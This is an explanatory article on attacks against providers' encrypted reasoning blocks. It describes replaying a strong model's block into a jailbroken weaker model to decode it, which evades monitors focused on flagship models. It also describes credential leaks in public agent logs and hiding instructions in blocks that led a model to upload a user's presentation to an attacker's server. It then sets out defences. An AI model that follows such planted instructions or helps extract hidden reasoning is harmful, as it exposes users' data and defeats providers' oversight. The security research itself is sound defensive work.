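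Fable 5 could use blocks from the other five Anthropic models, but it was the only one whose blocks the others could not use. Anthropic was therefore treating Fable 5's reasoning differently, perhaps to protect it from copying or because the format had changed. Blocks from Opus 4.8, another highly capable model, worked even in Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model available.

These results show looser checks than Green found with Claude in May. Anthropic may have relaxed its checks since then, or the two sets of tests may have used different models. The block's position may also have mattered. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 don't receive reasoning from earlier turns, so a block placed there would not affect them. Panfilov and colleagues tried different positions for different models and found that some responded only when the block was in a particular position.

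## Replaying a block into a weaker model to read it

Green mostly failed to get a model to repeat the secrets in a replayed block. Panfilov and colleagues succeeded by sending blocks from each company's most capable models to cheaper ones, which they could get to copy out the reasoning. In an 11 August 2026 update to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green wrote that the group had turned his post into a working attack.

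### Why the weaker model could read it

Encryption protects a block only while the customer holds it. When the customer sends it back, the server has to decrypt it, because a language model can't continue from ciphertext. The reasoning is then ordinary text in the model's context, next to the user's message. Only the model's training and any output filters keep the reasoning out of the answer.

Panfilov and colleagues illustrate this with an arithmetic problem. A customer asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The visible answer gives the factors, 1627 × 5003, and picks 5003. The search for those factors is in the encrypted block. The customer then opens a new session with Claude Haiku 4.5, attaches the block and asks for a transcript. The server validates the block, decrypts it and passes the text to Haiku as if Haiku had written it. Haiku's answer lists, in readable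 text, the small primes that Opus tried before it reached 1627.

The weaker model acted as what cryptographers call a decryption oracle, a system that decrypts messages for someone who doesn't have the key. The attacker needed only an ordinary API account, not the key or access to the company's servers or the models' weights.

The attack depended on the server accepting one model's blocks in a request to another, which worked for most combinations of models in July 2026. It also depended on some models being less thoroughly trained than others to keep their reasoning secret. Companies train their flagship models to refuse to disclose it. The effect appears in one decoded trace, from when the researchers asked GPT-5 whether it was a misaligned model. Its reasoning included several reminders that it must not reveal its chain of thought. Models built to be cheap and fast, such as Haiku 4.5 and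 GPT-5.6 Luna, often have weaker defences of this kind.

The researchers still needed a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. But they only had to jailbreak the weakest suitable model in each family. To get the same text directly from Opus 4.8, they would have had to overcome its stronger refusals and any filters the company runs on requests and outputs. Panfilov and colleagues consider a direct attack possible but much harder to carry out at scale.

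The difficulty varied by company. The same fixed request to Haiku 4.5 worked for Claude blocks throughout the main test. Luna, OpenAI's decoder model, is more capable than Haiku but was harder to use. The quality of its transcripts depended on the length of the trace and which model had produced it, and OpenAI's API blocked some outputs that copied long stretches of reasoning. Google's decoder, Gemini Robotics 1.6, gave noisier transcripts than Haiku. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.8 to keep its reasoning private, but the weak refusals of Haiku, its cheapest model, largely undid that protection.

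### How closely the text matched the original

The researchers had no original traces to check the decoded text against, so they compared lengths. In early July 2026, they gave each of 17 models from the three companies 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. For every problem, they noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported and then decoded the block. They sent the decoded text back to the model that had produced the block, as ordinary input, and noted how many tokens the API counted. Both counts had to come from the same model because different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

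The measure of fidelity is a simple ratio:

ratio = tokens in the decoded text / reasoning tokens billed

Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of decoded length to original length of 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of their original length. The decoded text was about five times as long as the provider's summary.

A close match in length rules out some obvious failures. If the decoder had refused or written a summary, the text would have been far too short. If it had ignored the block and made up its own reasoning, there would have been no reason for the text's length to follow the original's from one problem to the next.

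But the ratio measures only the amount of text. If the decoder wrote 1672 instead of 1627, or replaced a paragraph with a different one of the same length, the ratio would hardly change. The test also assumes that the providers' counts are exact, which Panfilov and colleagues think is reasonable because providers bill customers by them. They acknowledge that they cannot verify every extracted token.

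The median of 1.00 is also stronger evidence for Claude than for GPT or Gemini, because of how the researchers chose which decodings to keep. For Claude, Haiku's transcripts were consistently about the right length, and the researchers only had to discard refusals and obvious failures. For GPT blocks, they generated up to 50 candidates and kept the one whose length was closest to the billed count. For Gemini, they generated up to 20, kept the three closest in length and could then have another model merge them. Among 50 texts of varying length, one will probably be close to the target even if none is accurate.

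The provider's summaries are a better check on the decoded content. Anthropic derives its summary from the original trace, and the researchers' decoding requests included the block but not the summary. If an unusual detail appears in both the summary and the decoded text, it probably comes from the original trace.

A problem from AIME 2025 provides such a detail. It asks for the area of a region in three-dimensional space. In the decoded trace, Opus 4.8 considers an area of 225√3/2, drops it, and calculates the correct answer, 507√3. The summary also mentions an area of 225. That number plays no part in the correct solution, so Haiku is unlikely to have produced it by solving the problem. This is persuasive evidence that Haiku was copying a real trace, though it doesn't establish the exact wording of the rest. The credentials that the researchers later recovered from strangers' logs are further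 evidence, since a decoder could hardly have guessed them.

### The cost, and what monitoring would miss

Panfilov and colleagues put the cost of decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 at about $720. They allow 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 tokens of output per trace, or 120 million tokens in each direction. Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which gives the same figure:

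120 × $1 + 120 × $5 = $720

Many traces are much shorter than this. On a set of 90 mathematics and programming problems, the median decoded trace was about 1,100 tokens for Opus 4.8 and 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Decoding 10,000 traces of 1,100 tokens would cost about $66 at Haiku's prices.

However, the estimate covers only one attempt per trace. Fifty attempts, the most the researchers made for a GPT block in the main test, would raise the cost from $720 to $36,000 at the same prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of generating the reasoning with the stronger model. The whole project, including the search of public logs, used about $30,000 of API credits, which a small company could easily afford.

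Zhang and colleagues also used 10,000 prompts in the distillation experiment described earlier, in which a small model improved after training on reconstructed reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that genuine traces would be more useful for such training, but they did not report training a model on the traces they decoded, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

A company that monitors only its best models could easily miss the extraction. Opus 4.8 would receive ordinary programming questions and answer them normally. The suspicious request for a transcript of hidden reasoning would go to Haiku 4.5, where Panfilov and colleagues expect less monitoring. An attacker who used blocks that other people had posted online would not need to contact the stronger model.

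To catch extraction by monitoring the weaker model, the company would have to notice what the customer was asking Haiku to do with the reasoning. The presence of a block from another model would not be suspicious in itself, since customers also switched models for legitimate reasons. The providers instead changed how they validate blocks, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce their results.

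### Summaries that misdescribed the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues also used decoded traces to check the summaries that customers receive. They decoded reasoning on AIME 2025 problems and kept only the traces whose length was within 5% of the reported count, which left 18 from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They used language models to flag possible discrepancies, then read every trace alongside its summary.

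Their main example is Problem 14, which concerns a pentagon and the point with the smallest total distance to its corners. As described earlier, the trace opens with the answer but the summary does not. The model is less assured in the rest of the trace, where it tries to remember the solution, places the problem in the 2019 competition, and repeatedly interrupts its calculation to recall more. The summary describes this as a steady investigation in which a pattern is "emerging".

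Other models handled the same problem differently. GPT-5.6 Sol calculated coordinates for the corners and began narrowing down the point's location by trial and error. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed a long line of reasoning that turned out to be wrong.

Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of the 18 traces. In 8 of those cases, according to Panfilov and colleagues, the summary also gave the answer first, so a reader could have noticed. By that count, a summary that omits the early answer, as in Problem 14, is unusual.

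The ninth case, a problem about finding the area of a rectangle inside a circle, is subtler. The printed summary does open with the answer, 293, but it has "Let me set up coordinates" where the trace has "Let me verify by computing". The calculation that follows is almost identical in both. A reader of the summary could easily think the model got 293 from the calculation, when it was checking a number it already had.

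In the problem about the three-dimensional region, the summary drops a question mark, so the abandoned guess at the area reads as a fact. A few sentences later, the summary gives the correct area without explaining why the two differ.

A summary from GPT-5.6 Sol is worse. The problem is to find a probability involving twelve letters arranged in pairs. In the trace, the model counts 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and reduces the fraction to 128/693. The summary omits all of this and instead describes listing words in alphabetical order and being clear for the user, apparently because it covers only the end of the trace, where the model was deciding how to present its answer.

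Panfilov and colleagues think these faults are consistent with a less capable model writing the summaries. A summary a fifth as long as the original has to leave things out, and most omissions do no harm. Turning a guess into a statement is more serious because it changes what the reader believes the model knew. Still, 33 traces from one mathematics competition can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The competition's answers are also public, so the model probably started from a remembered answer more often than it otherwise would.

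Some decoded traces also contained harmful detail that was absent from the visible answer, as in the car-theft example.

### Hard-to-read reasoning in GPT models

The fragmentary GPT-5 trace mentioned earlier came from a request to think in depth about an obscure topic in chemistry and to answer only "Ready". The trace runs through several reactions, with doubts about whether each is obscure enough, and ends with the choice of the Neber rearrangement. A chemist could follow much of it with some effort.

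A GPT-5.5 trace about building parts of a web page starts with "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need." Willison, who quoted the passage in August 2026, thought it was clearly never intended for people to read.

The strangest published example is a long GPT-5 trace from a session debugging a home-made operating system. Many of its sentences break off, and words such as "overshadow" and "marinade" recur with no obvious meaning. Yet some of the work is competent. At one point, the model flags a possible error because two memory figures differ, then subtracts the starting address and correctly concludes that they agree. Someone monitoring this trace could follow the arithmetic but would struggle to say why the model tried each idea.

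The decoder might have introduced some of the oddities. The chemistry trace had the right number of tokens, but this doesn't rule out garbling, because garbled text can have the right length too. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Schoen and colleagues reported similar features in 2025, before anyone had published this attack, which is better evidence that the style is genuine.

Some GPT and Claude blocks decoded into Chinese, Russian or Japanese, always matching the language of the conversation. Panfilov and colleagues also could not tell whether the original model had reasoned in that language or the decoder had translated its reasoning. The decoded traces are therefore better evidence of what a model considered than of its exact wording.

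### Claude's reasoning as a test of Kimi-K3

Panfilov and colleagues also searched the decoded traces for signs that other developers had trained their models on Claude's or GPT's output. Their most detailed test involved Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone running an open-weight model can write the first few words of its reasoning and let the model continue, which is called prefilling.

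The researchers used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Half were on science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). For each question, they prefilled Kimi-K3 with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, and Kimi-K3 wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. They also ran the same questions without a prefill.

One question was about the order of certain short, unstressed words in Old Russian. Kimi-K3's answer began with the order itself when there was no prefill, but with the prefill "This is about Old Russian" it began by explaining that these words followed a strict ranking and crediting the linguist A. A. Zaliznyak, much as Opus 4.8's answer did.

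To measure the resemblance, the researchers counted the words and short phrases each answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus 4.8's answer. They took batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, kept the closest match in each batch, and averaged the results. They did the same with Inkling, another open-weight model, as a control.

| Model | Questions | Overlap with Opus 4.8's answer, no prefill | Overlap with Opus 4.8 prefill |
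|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | STEM | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi-K3 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | STEM | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |

The prefill brought Kimi-K3 closer to Opus 4.8's answer on 29 of the 30 questions. Inkling barely changed. Keeping the closest match raises all the scores both with and without the prefill, so it doesn't explain the difference.

To test whether Kimi-K3 readily imitates any model whose words it is given, the researchers prefilled it with Inkling's reasoning and prefilled Inkling with Kimi-K3's. Neither model moved significantly closer to the other's answers. In this comparison, the effect was therefore specific to Claude's reasoning, but Inkling is only one alternative source.

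A further test looked for memorised text. If a model has probability *p* of reproducing a passage exactly in one attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even with the 1% prefill, Kimi-K3 would typically need around 10 billion attempts to reproduce the next 16 tokens of Opus 4.8's reasoning, which gives no sign of practical memorisation. It would need only about 400,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of the visible answer, while Inkling and another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would need more than 100 trillion.

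The researchers also compared the reasoning style of six open-weight models with that of Opus 4.8 on 90 mathematics and programming problems. They prefilled each model with four words from Opus 4.8 and trained a classifier to distinguish the model's reasoning from Opus 4.8's. A score of 1 means the classifier separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The prefill lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi-K3 and from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2, so both were still easy to distinguish from Opus 4.8. Much of the change appeared after a single prefilled word, which suggests that the prefill triggered a style the models could already produce.

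Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". It used few problems, mostly from benchmarks, and imperfectly decoded traces. They ran the open models through outside hosting services whose settings they did not control. The providers had closed the route before the analysis, so the researchers had to rely on traces they already had.

Even if Kimi-K3 did learn its style from Claude, it could have learned it from Claude's visible answers rather than its hidden reasoning. Those answers are widely available online and could have entered the training data without deliberate copying. Kimi-K3 is more familiar with the answers than with the reasoning, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits training on stolen traces.

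## Leaked secrets and hidden instructions in shared agent logs

Extracting encrypted reasoning could expose users' data, because a model's reasoning also contains whatever the user gave it to work on, and developers had been posting encrypted blocks online in their agents' logs. When Matthew Green published his replay tests in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* in May 2026, he told readers not to expect "a particularly exciting vulnerability". At the time, it seemed to be a problem for the AI companies, which were trying to hide the reasoning.

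An agent's log, or trajectory, records the user's messages, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results. It can easily include the encrypted blocks too, because the program has to keep them. Some researchers publish logs so others can check or repeat an experiment. Other logs go online almost by accident. In one session that Panfilov and colleagues decoded, the user asked GPT-5.3-Codex to commit everything to a code repository, and the model detected that a script had added session logs to the commit.

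A developer who searches a log for passwords and names before publishing it won't find any that are in the reasoning blocks, because the blocks are encrypted. In July 2026, a stranger could still decode the blocks by replaying them into a weaker model.

### A scan of 6,708 public logs

To find out what such blocks contained, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent logs from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code, models and data. They decoded 315,320 blocks, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models. They also looked for Gemini logs, but decoded no Gemini blocks.

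The researchers used language models to search the decoded text in two stages. Haiku 4.5 first flagged 27,165 blocks (8.6%) as possibly sensitive, but many contained only dummy passwords or the names of settings. A second, stricter check of 6,950 flagged blocks found real private data in 1,028.

That is 0.3% of all the decoded blocks, but 328 of the logs, or 4.9%, had at least one leak. The rate per log is much higher because the average log contained 47 blocks. It is also more useful, since a developer who shares a log shares all of its blocks.

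Both rates are rough. The second check covered only about a quarter of the flagged blocks, and the researchers don't explain why. If the rest leaked at the same rate, the total would be about 4,000 blocks, or 1.3%, but the unchecked blocks may have been less likely to contain leaks. The rates also include logs from benchmarks, in which agents do set tasks, sometimes for a fictional person with a made-up passport and payment card.

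### How many secrets, and how serious

Panfilov and colleagues give several totals for the private data they found, which they call artifacts. The totals are consistent, although they look inconsistent at first. They count each distinct value once, however often it appeared.

| Type of artifact | All logs | Without benchmark logs | Of these, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
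| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The researchers' figure of 912 artifacts is the sum of the first three rows for all logs. Their figure of 704 excludes the benchmark logs but includes the "other" row. Removing the benchmark logs reduces personal information the most, by almost half, and eliminates all nine payment cards. It may also remove a few real secrets, because the people who ran the benchmarks could have exposed their own.

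The 704 artifacts vary a lot in seriousness. The largest group is 279 file or repository paths, which are often harmless. The second check should have excluded them, because its instructions classed file paths as non-artifacts. But those instructions also required the model to accept a whole group of values if any one of them was real, so some paths may have been included alongside a real secret.

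The credentials are more worrying, because an API key lets whoever holds it use a service at the owner's expense, and a database password can expose other people's data. Ordinary users' logs contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The check counted any well-formed key, even if the surrounding text described it as revoked or expired, so the number that still worked is unknown.

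Some of the personal information belonged to people who had no say in whether the logs went online and had probably never used the agent. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes through a list of hair appointments that gives each client's name, the price and the commission.

Of the 704 artifacts, 640 appeared in the visible part of the log, where anyone could have read them. In this sample, the flaw therefore exposed only 64 artifacts that the users had not already exposed themselves.

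Panfilov and colleagues suggest that in the 64 cases, the user may have deleted the value from the visible text before publishing the log, or the model may have taken it from a memory of earlier sessions. Decoding errors could also account for some, since one wrong character in a long key would keep it from matching the visible copy.

The researchers argue that the small share is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had removed every secret from the visible text. I think this is a valid warning for careful users, although most users in the sample had evidently not cleaned their logs.

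The scan also covered only public logs. The researchers assume that private logs contain more secrets, which is plausible because companies use agents on customer data and production systems. An attacker would first have to obtain those logs, but a leaked backup or a badly protected shared folder would be enough.

One part of the study used data with known contents from ClawBench, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks on websites for a fictional person called Alex Green. The researchers decoded 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5. Alex Green's email address appeared in both models' reasoning, but the password or session token appeared only in Opus's. The two models may have needed different details in their reasoning, so this difference doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is less likely to repeat secrets or that the decoding failed.

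### Why cleaning up a log can add secrets to it

Leaks repeatedly occurred because a user had asked the agent to remove private data. For example, a developer might paste an API key into a session and later ask the agent to clean everything up for publication. The model has to search the history for strings to remove, and it often writes them down in its reasoning. The API then returns that reasoning as a new encrypted block, which the program adds to the log.

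An agent can remove every secret from the visible text of a log and still leave a list of them in the newest encrypted reasoning block, so the log may be less safe than it looks. Panfilov and colleagues found a real example in which GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys it had to remove before a repository went on GitHub.

A secret can end up in a model's reasoning even when the model keeps it out of its reply. In another session, a user pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the danger and decided not to repeat the key in its reply, but it had already copied the key into its reasoning.

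Researchers had already seen this behaviour in models whose reasoning anyone can read. *Leaky Thoughts* (Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested open models as personal assistants. In the main test, each prompt gave the model an invented user's profile with 26 facts, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about one of the facts. The model had to decide whether sharing that fact was appropriate, and was told to use placeholders such as `<name>` instead of private data in its reasoning.

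The models rarely used placeholders as instructed. Seven of the eight reasoning models did so in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the traces contained at least one of the private facts. The researchers classified a sample of these leaks by hand and found that about three-quarters were simple recall. For example, a model asked whether to share the user's age would begin by noting that the user was 34.

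These rates are far higher than the 0.3% in the public logs, but every prompt in *Leaky Thoughts* contained private data and a question about it. An agent fixing software may go through hundreds of steps without needing a name or a password. The earlier study is therefore more useful for explaining the leaks than for predicting how common they are. A model asked about a piece of private data tends to write it down, and asking it to clean up a log means asking about all the private data there at once.

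Green and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning in three of the models. Raising it from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the models' answers more discreet, by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. If the same is true of the hidden reasoning in commercial models, longer reasoning could make the visible part of a log safer and the encrypted part more dangerous.

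When Green and colleagues replaced private facts in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer, the models leaked less private information (by about 3 points) but also shared less of what the task required (by about 8 points). *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* instead trains models to leave personal data out of their reasoning. I expect this training to help less with clean-up requests, because a coding agent may still need the exact characters of a password to find and delete it.

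A search for specific strings can miss private information that a model infers. A model might work out from a calendar and a pharmacy bill that someone is ill, for instance, even if no document mentions an illness. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether four models would combine fragments of private information into a sensitive conclusion. With reasoning turned on, the share of final answers that leaked fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but in some cases the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. The scan of public logs would probably have missed this, because its second check looked for concrete values such as keys and addresses.

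### Instructions hidden in a block

Blocks can also carry instructions into someone else's session. An attacker can get a model to reason about an instruction, then save the block that comes back. That block passes the tamper check because the provider's server encrypted the attacker's text and gave it a valid authentication tag. The check would reject an instruction the attacker wrote straight into a block.

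If another user's program sends that block, the model receives the text as its own earlier reasoning and can easily treat the instruction as part of its existing plan.

This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Attackers usually hide them in a web page or document, where a person or a filter can in principle spot them. Here, anyone checking the log would see only random-looking characters. The model may also be more likely to follow the instructions because they appear to be its own text.

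Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. In the first, they had o4-mini reason about an instruction to send a copy of any PowerPoint file to an outside server, supposedly as a backup. They moved the block to a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

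The second demonstration used a long Opus 4.7 log from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve language models by training them further. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to keep notes on the research method in a text file and upload the file after every update. They inserted the resulting reasoning block near the end of the log. When Opus continued the work, it kept the notes and uploaded them after each change.

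The demonstrations prove that the attack was possible and that the instruction could pass from a weaker model to a stronger one. They don't show how often it would work, because the researchers played both attacker and victim and reported one success in each set-up without the number of attempts. The researchers reported no hidden instructions in the public logs, but they were scanning for private data and could easily have missed them.

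The attack also left visible traces. Although the instruction was hidden, the upload code was visible in the PowerPoint script, and an agent's uploads would normally appear among its tool calls too. A monitor would have a reasonable chance of catching the attack if it checked what the model does, but would miss it if it checked only the text going into the model.

An attacker also needs a victim who will use a stranger's blocks. The most likely victims are people who resume a published run because repeating days of an agent's work would be expensive, or companies whose agents reuse shared or stored sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could even instruct the model to copy the block into further sessions, but they did not test this.

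### Advice for people who share or reuse logs

The attacks had stopped working by August 2026, but anyone who decoded a block before then may still have the text. In an advisory published by the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise users who shared logs containing these blocks to assume that everything the model reasoned about in them may have leaked. They told Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, about their findings before publishing them.

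Anyone publishing a log should delete the encrypted blocks as well as clean the visible text, because the blocks can contain private information that nobody outside the provider can edit out. The fields to delete are OpenAI's `encrypted_content`, Google's `thoughtSignature` (or `signature`), and Anthropic's `signature` and, in its redacted blocks, `data`. OpenAI's compaction items are best deleted too, since their contents are just as unreadable.

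If an agent helps to clean the log, the developer should delete the reasoning blocks after it has finished, because the clean-up can add new ones. Deleting the fields with an ordinary program, without a model, is safer still. The published log will remain readable, but anyone who resumes the work won't have the original reasoning.

Deleting the encrypted blocks from a public log may not remove every copy, because other people may have saved the log and a code repository normally keeps old versions of its files. The owner should also revoke and replace any password or key that the agent could have seen, even if it never appeared in the visible text. Providers can make old blocks unreadable by retiring the keys that encrypted them, but this doesn't protect secrets that someone has already extracted. A leaked name or medical history can't be replaced, which is a good reason to give an agent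 only the personal data the task requires.

Companies should also keep raw logs out of shared folders and repositories. This is harder for customers with zero data retention agreements, who have to store the blocks themselves. They should delete the blocks when the task is over and, until then, protect them as carefully as the passwords and customer records that may be inside.

People who reuse logs should not send blocks from anyone they don't trust. To continue a stranger's run, they can delete all the blocks and start a new turn from the visible text. Google's and Anthropic's rules generally allow this once a turn has finished, though the model may do somewhat worse without its earlier reasoning. The visible text could still contain an ordinary prompt injection, but the user can read it before giving it to the agent.

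## Binding a block to its user, conversation and model

Someone who shares an agent's log can protect the contents of the encrypted blocks only by deleting them. A provider can also use context binding, which ties each block to the user, conversation or model it came from, so that the provider's server rejects it anywhere else. Panfilov and colleagues propose a design for this in an appendix to their August 2026 paper. The simplest parts of the design impose very little burden. The more demanding parts stop more attacks but also interfere with things honest customers do.

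### The user's identity

The easiest fix, described earlier, is for the provider to include the customer's account ID in the block's associated data and have the server reject the block if a different account sends it.

In July 2026, this check would have prevented strangers from decoding the blocks in public logs and attackers from planting a block in another customer's session. The drawback is that people resuming someone else's published run would have to do so without the original reasoning.

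The check does very little to prevent copying. A competitor who wants Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning can generate the blocks and replay them from the same account, so the IDs match. The check helps only if the provider bans that account. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* points out that the blocks collected there are then harder to use from a new account.

The provider also has to decide what counts as one user. A company may have separate accounts for different teams and want to move a conversation between them. Anthropic's check automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation.

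### A separate key for each account

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green advised providers to improve their key management so that nobody could replay a block across sessions or accounts. He suspected that accounts shared a key. Giving each account its own key would stop replay between accounts.

The account ID achieves the same thing with less work, but with separate keys, a thief who stole one account's key could read only that account's blocks. The provider wouldn't have to store millions of keys, because it could calculate each one from a master key and the account ID. It would have to guard the master key especially well, since anyone who had it could calculate all the others.

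Separate keys would also make it much less likely that two blocks encrypted with the same key share a nonce. For a trillion blocks spread evenly over a million accounts, giving each account its own key would reduce the chance of any such repeat from about 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 160 billion. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the server also check that each nonce is new before it issues a block, which would require it to keep a counter or a record of past nonces.

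Finally, using a separate key for each account makes it easier to respond to an attack. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a provider could respond to suspicious replays by revoking the blocks involved or the key that encrypted them. Revoking one account's key would affect only that account, rather than interrupting every customer's work as revoking a shared key would.

### The model

The July attack relied on passing a strong model's reasoning to a weak one. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the API could reject any block produced by a model version other than the one the customer is calling. An attacker would then have to get Opus 4.8's reasoning out of Opus 4.8 itself, which has stronger refusals than Haiku 4.5.

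A strict rule like this would also affect customers with a good reason to switch models during a task. A common compromise is to let blocks pass between models in only one direction. For example, Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5.1 read blocks from earlier Claude models but doesn't let those models read blocks from Fable 5.1.

However, a newer model doesn't necessarily have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's models already followed a one-way pattern in July 2026, but the researchers could decode GPT-5's reasoning with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. A safer rule would let reasoning move only to models that are at least as good at keeping it secret, but the provider would have to test and rank its models to apply that rule.

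### A hash chain through the conversation

To stop someone moving a block to another conversation, the server has to check what came before it. Panfilov and colleagues mention the strictest option, which is to include the exact prompt and all preceding history in the tamper check. But this would break compaction, switching to a cheaper model, and forking, where a customer starts a second conversation from a point in the first.

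The researchers therefore propose a lighter scheme, a chain in which each block depends only on its session and the previous block. The chain uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding a different text with that hash is practically impossible.

The paper uses one symbol for both a block's reasoning and its hash. Writing *rₙ* for the reasoning in block *n*, and *hₙ* for the hash in that block's associated data, the formula is

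*hₙ₊₁* = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(*rₙ* ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining values end to end. The salts are extra values that go into the hash, presumably to prevent someone who can see the hash from using it to check guesses about the hidden reasoning. If that is the purpose, the provider has to keep the salts secret.

Suppose Ana asks a model to fix a login bug in session S1. The model looks at the retry code (*r₁*), finds that it uses an expired token (*r₂*) and plans the repair (*r₃*). Block 1 has nothing before it, so the provider has to choose a starting value. The other two blocks carry these hashes:

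*h₂* = H(Ana ∥ S1 ∥ H(*r₁* ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

*h₃* = H(Ana ∥ S1 ∥ H(*r₂* ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

Here is what happens when Ana sends the blocks back in three different ways:

- **Normal continuation.** Ana sends all three blocks and a new message. The server decrypts block 1, uses *r₁* to recalculate *h₂*, and finds that it matches. It does the same with *r₂* and *h₃*. It accepts the request and uses *r₃* to calculate the hash for block 4.
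- **One block in a new session.** Ana sends only block 3, in session S2. The server has a different session ID and no *r₂*, so it can't reproduce *h₃*. It rejects the block.
- **The whole conversation again.** Ana sends all three blocks in order under S1, but her new message asks the model to copy out its reasoning. Every value in the calculation is the same as in the normal continuation, so the server accepts the request.

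Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the chain doesn't prevent someone from replaying a whole conversation. They argue that it still makes attacks much harder, because the attacker needs the full session and not just one block. This argument works well for long agent logs, where someone may have only a fragment. It is weaker for copying, because a competitor can ask one question per session and already have the full session, which is just the question and a single block.

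The formula also leaves out the model, so customers can move a conversation to a cheaper model, but the replay in the third case would work on Haiku as well as on Opus. To stop it, the provider would need a separate check on the model, which would remove some of the flexibility the chain is meant to preserve.

The session ID also has a weakness. A stateless server keeps no list of sessions, so the client presumably has to send the ID back, and anyone who copies a block may be able to copy its ID too. In that case block 1 would pass, although block 3 would still fail without *r₂*.

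The formula as printed covers the reasoning but not the visible messages, so Ana could keep the three blocks and rewrite everything around them. Anthropic has since introduced a stricter check that covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and every message before a block. This prevents a developer from changing the text before a block, but not from adding any message after it. Each block also records the one before it, so a developer can remove blocks from the start of the history but not from the middle.

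### Order, completeness and reuse

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a chained design could have:

1. **Order.** If one block depends on another, the server can verify which came first.
2. **Full integrity.** Each block directly follows its predecessor, with nothing missing in between.
3. **Leak monitoring.** The provider continually checks published or reported text for exact matches with decoded reasoning that turns up in support requests and abuse reports, and flags the account involved.
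4. **No second use.** The server never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or any other.

When a customer compacts a conversation, order is easy to keep because the remaining blocks stay in the same sequence, but full integrity is harder. If Ana removes block 2, block 3 still contains a hash of the missing *r₂*, so the provider would have to recalculate that hash and all the later ones.

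To avoid this, the researchers recommend a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose a conversation has four blocks with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The server hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results together to get the root of the tree:

root = H(H(*a* ∥ *b*) ∥ H(*c* ∥ *d*))

If Ana then removes blocks 1 and 2, the provider can delete *a* and *b* and keep only H(*a* ∥ *b*) and the root. When she sends blocks 3 and 4, the server recalculates H(*c* ∥ *d*), combines it with the value it kept, and compares the result with the root. A match shows that the two blocks are unchanged, next to each other and in their original place. A fork would start a new branch of the tree, sharing everything before the fork with the original.

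The provider has to keep only a few short hashes per session, far less data than the reasoning itself. The hashes are still a record of the conversation, so the API would no longer be completely stateless.

The rule against using a block twice causes a bigger problem, because stateless clients have to resend their earlier blocks with each request. An agent that makes ten requests and gets one block from each sends back 45 blocks in total, only 9 of them for the first time. The rule as written would reject the other 36, so the conversation would fail at the third request, when the client sends block 1 for the second time.

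A provider could loosen the rule so that each block can be the newest in the history only once. Normal conversations would then work, but forks and retries after a network error would fail. The server would also have to record which blocks customers had already continued from.

Even then, an attacker could ask for the reasoning the first time they continued from the block. The rule would limit them to one attempt per block. This would probably have mattered more for OpenAI's blocks than for Claude's, because OpenAI's often took many attempts to decode.

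### Keeping the reasoning on the server

A provider can also keep the reasoning on its own servers, as OpenAI does by default, and give the customer only an identifier. A leaked log would then contain nothing to decrypt, and the provider could delete the reasoning whenever it wanted.

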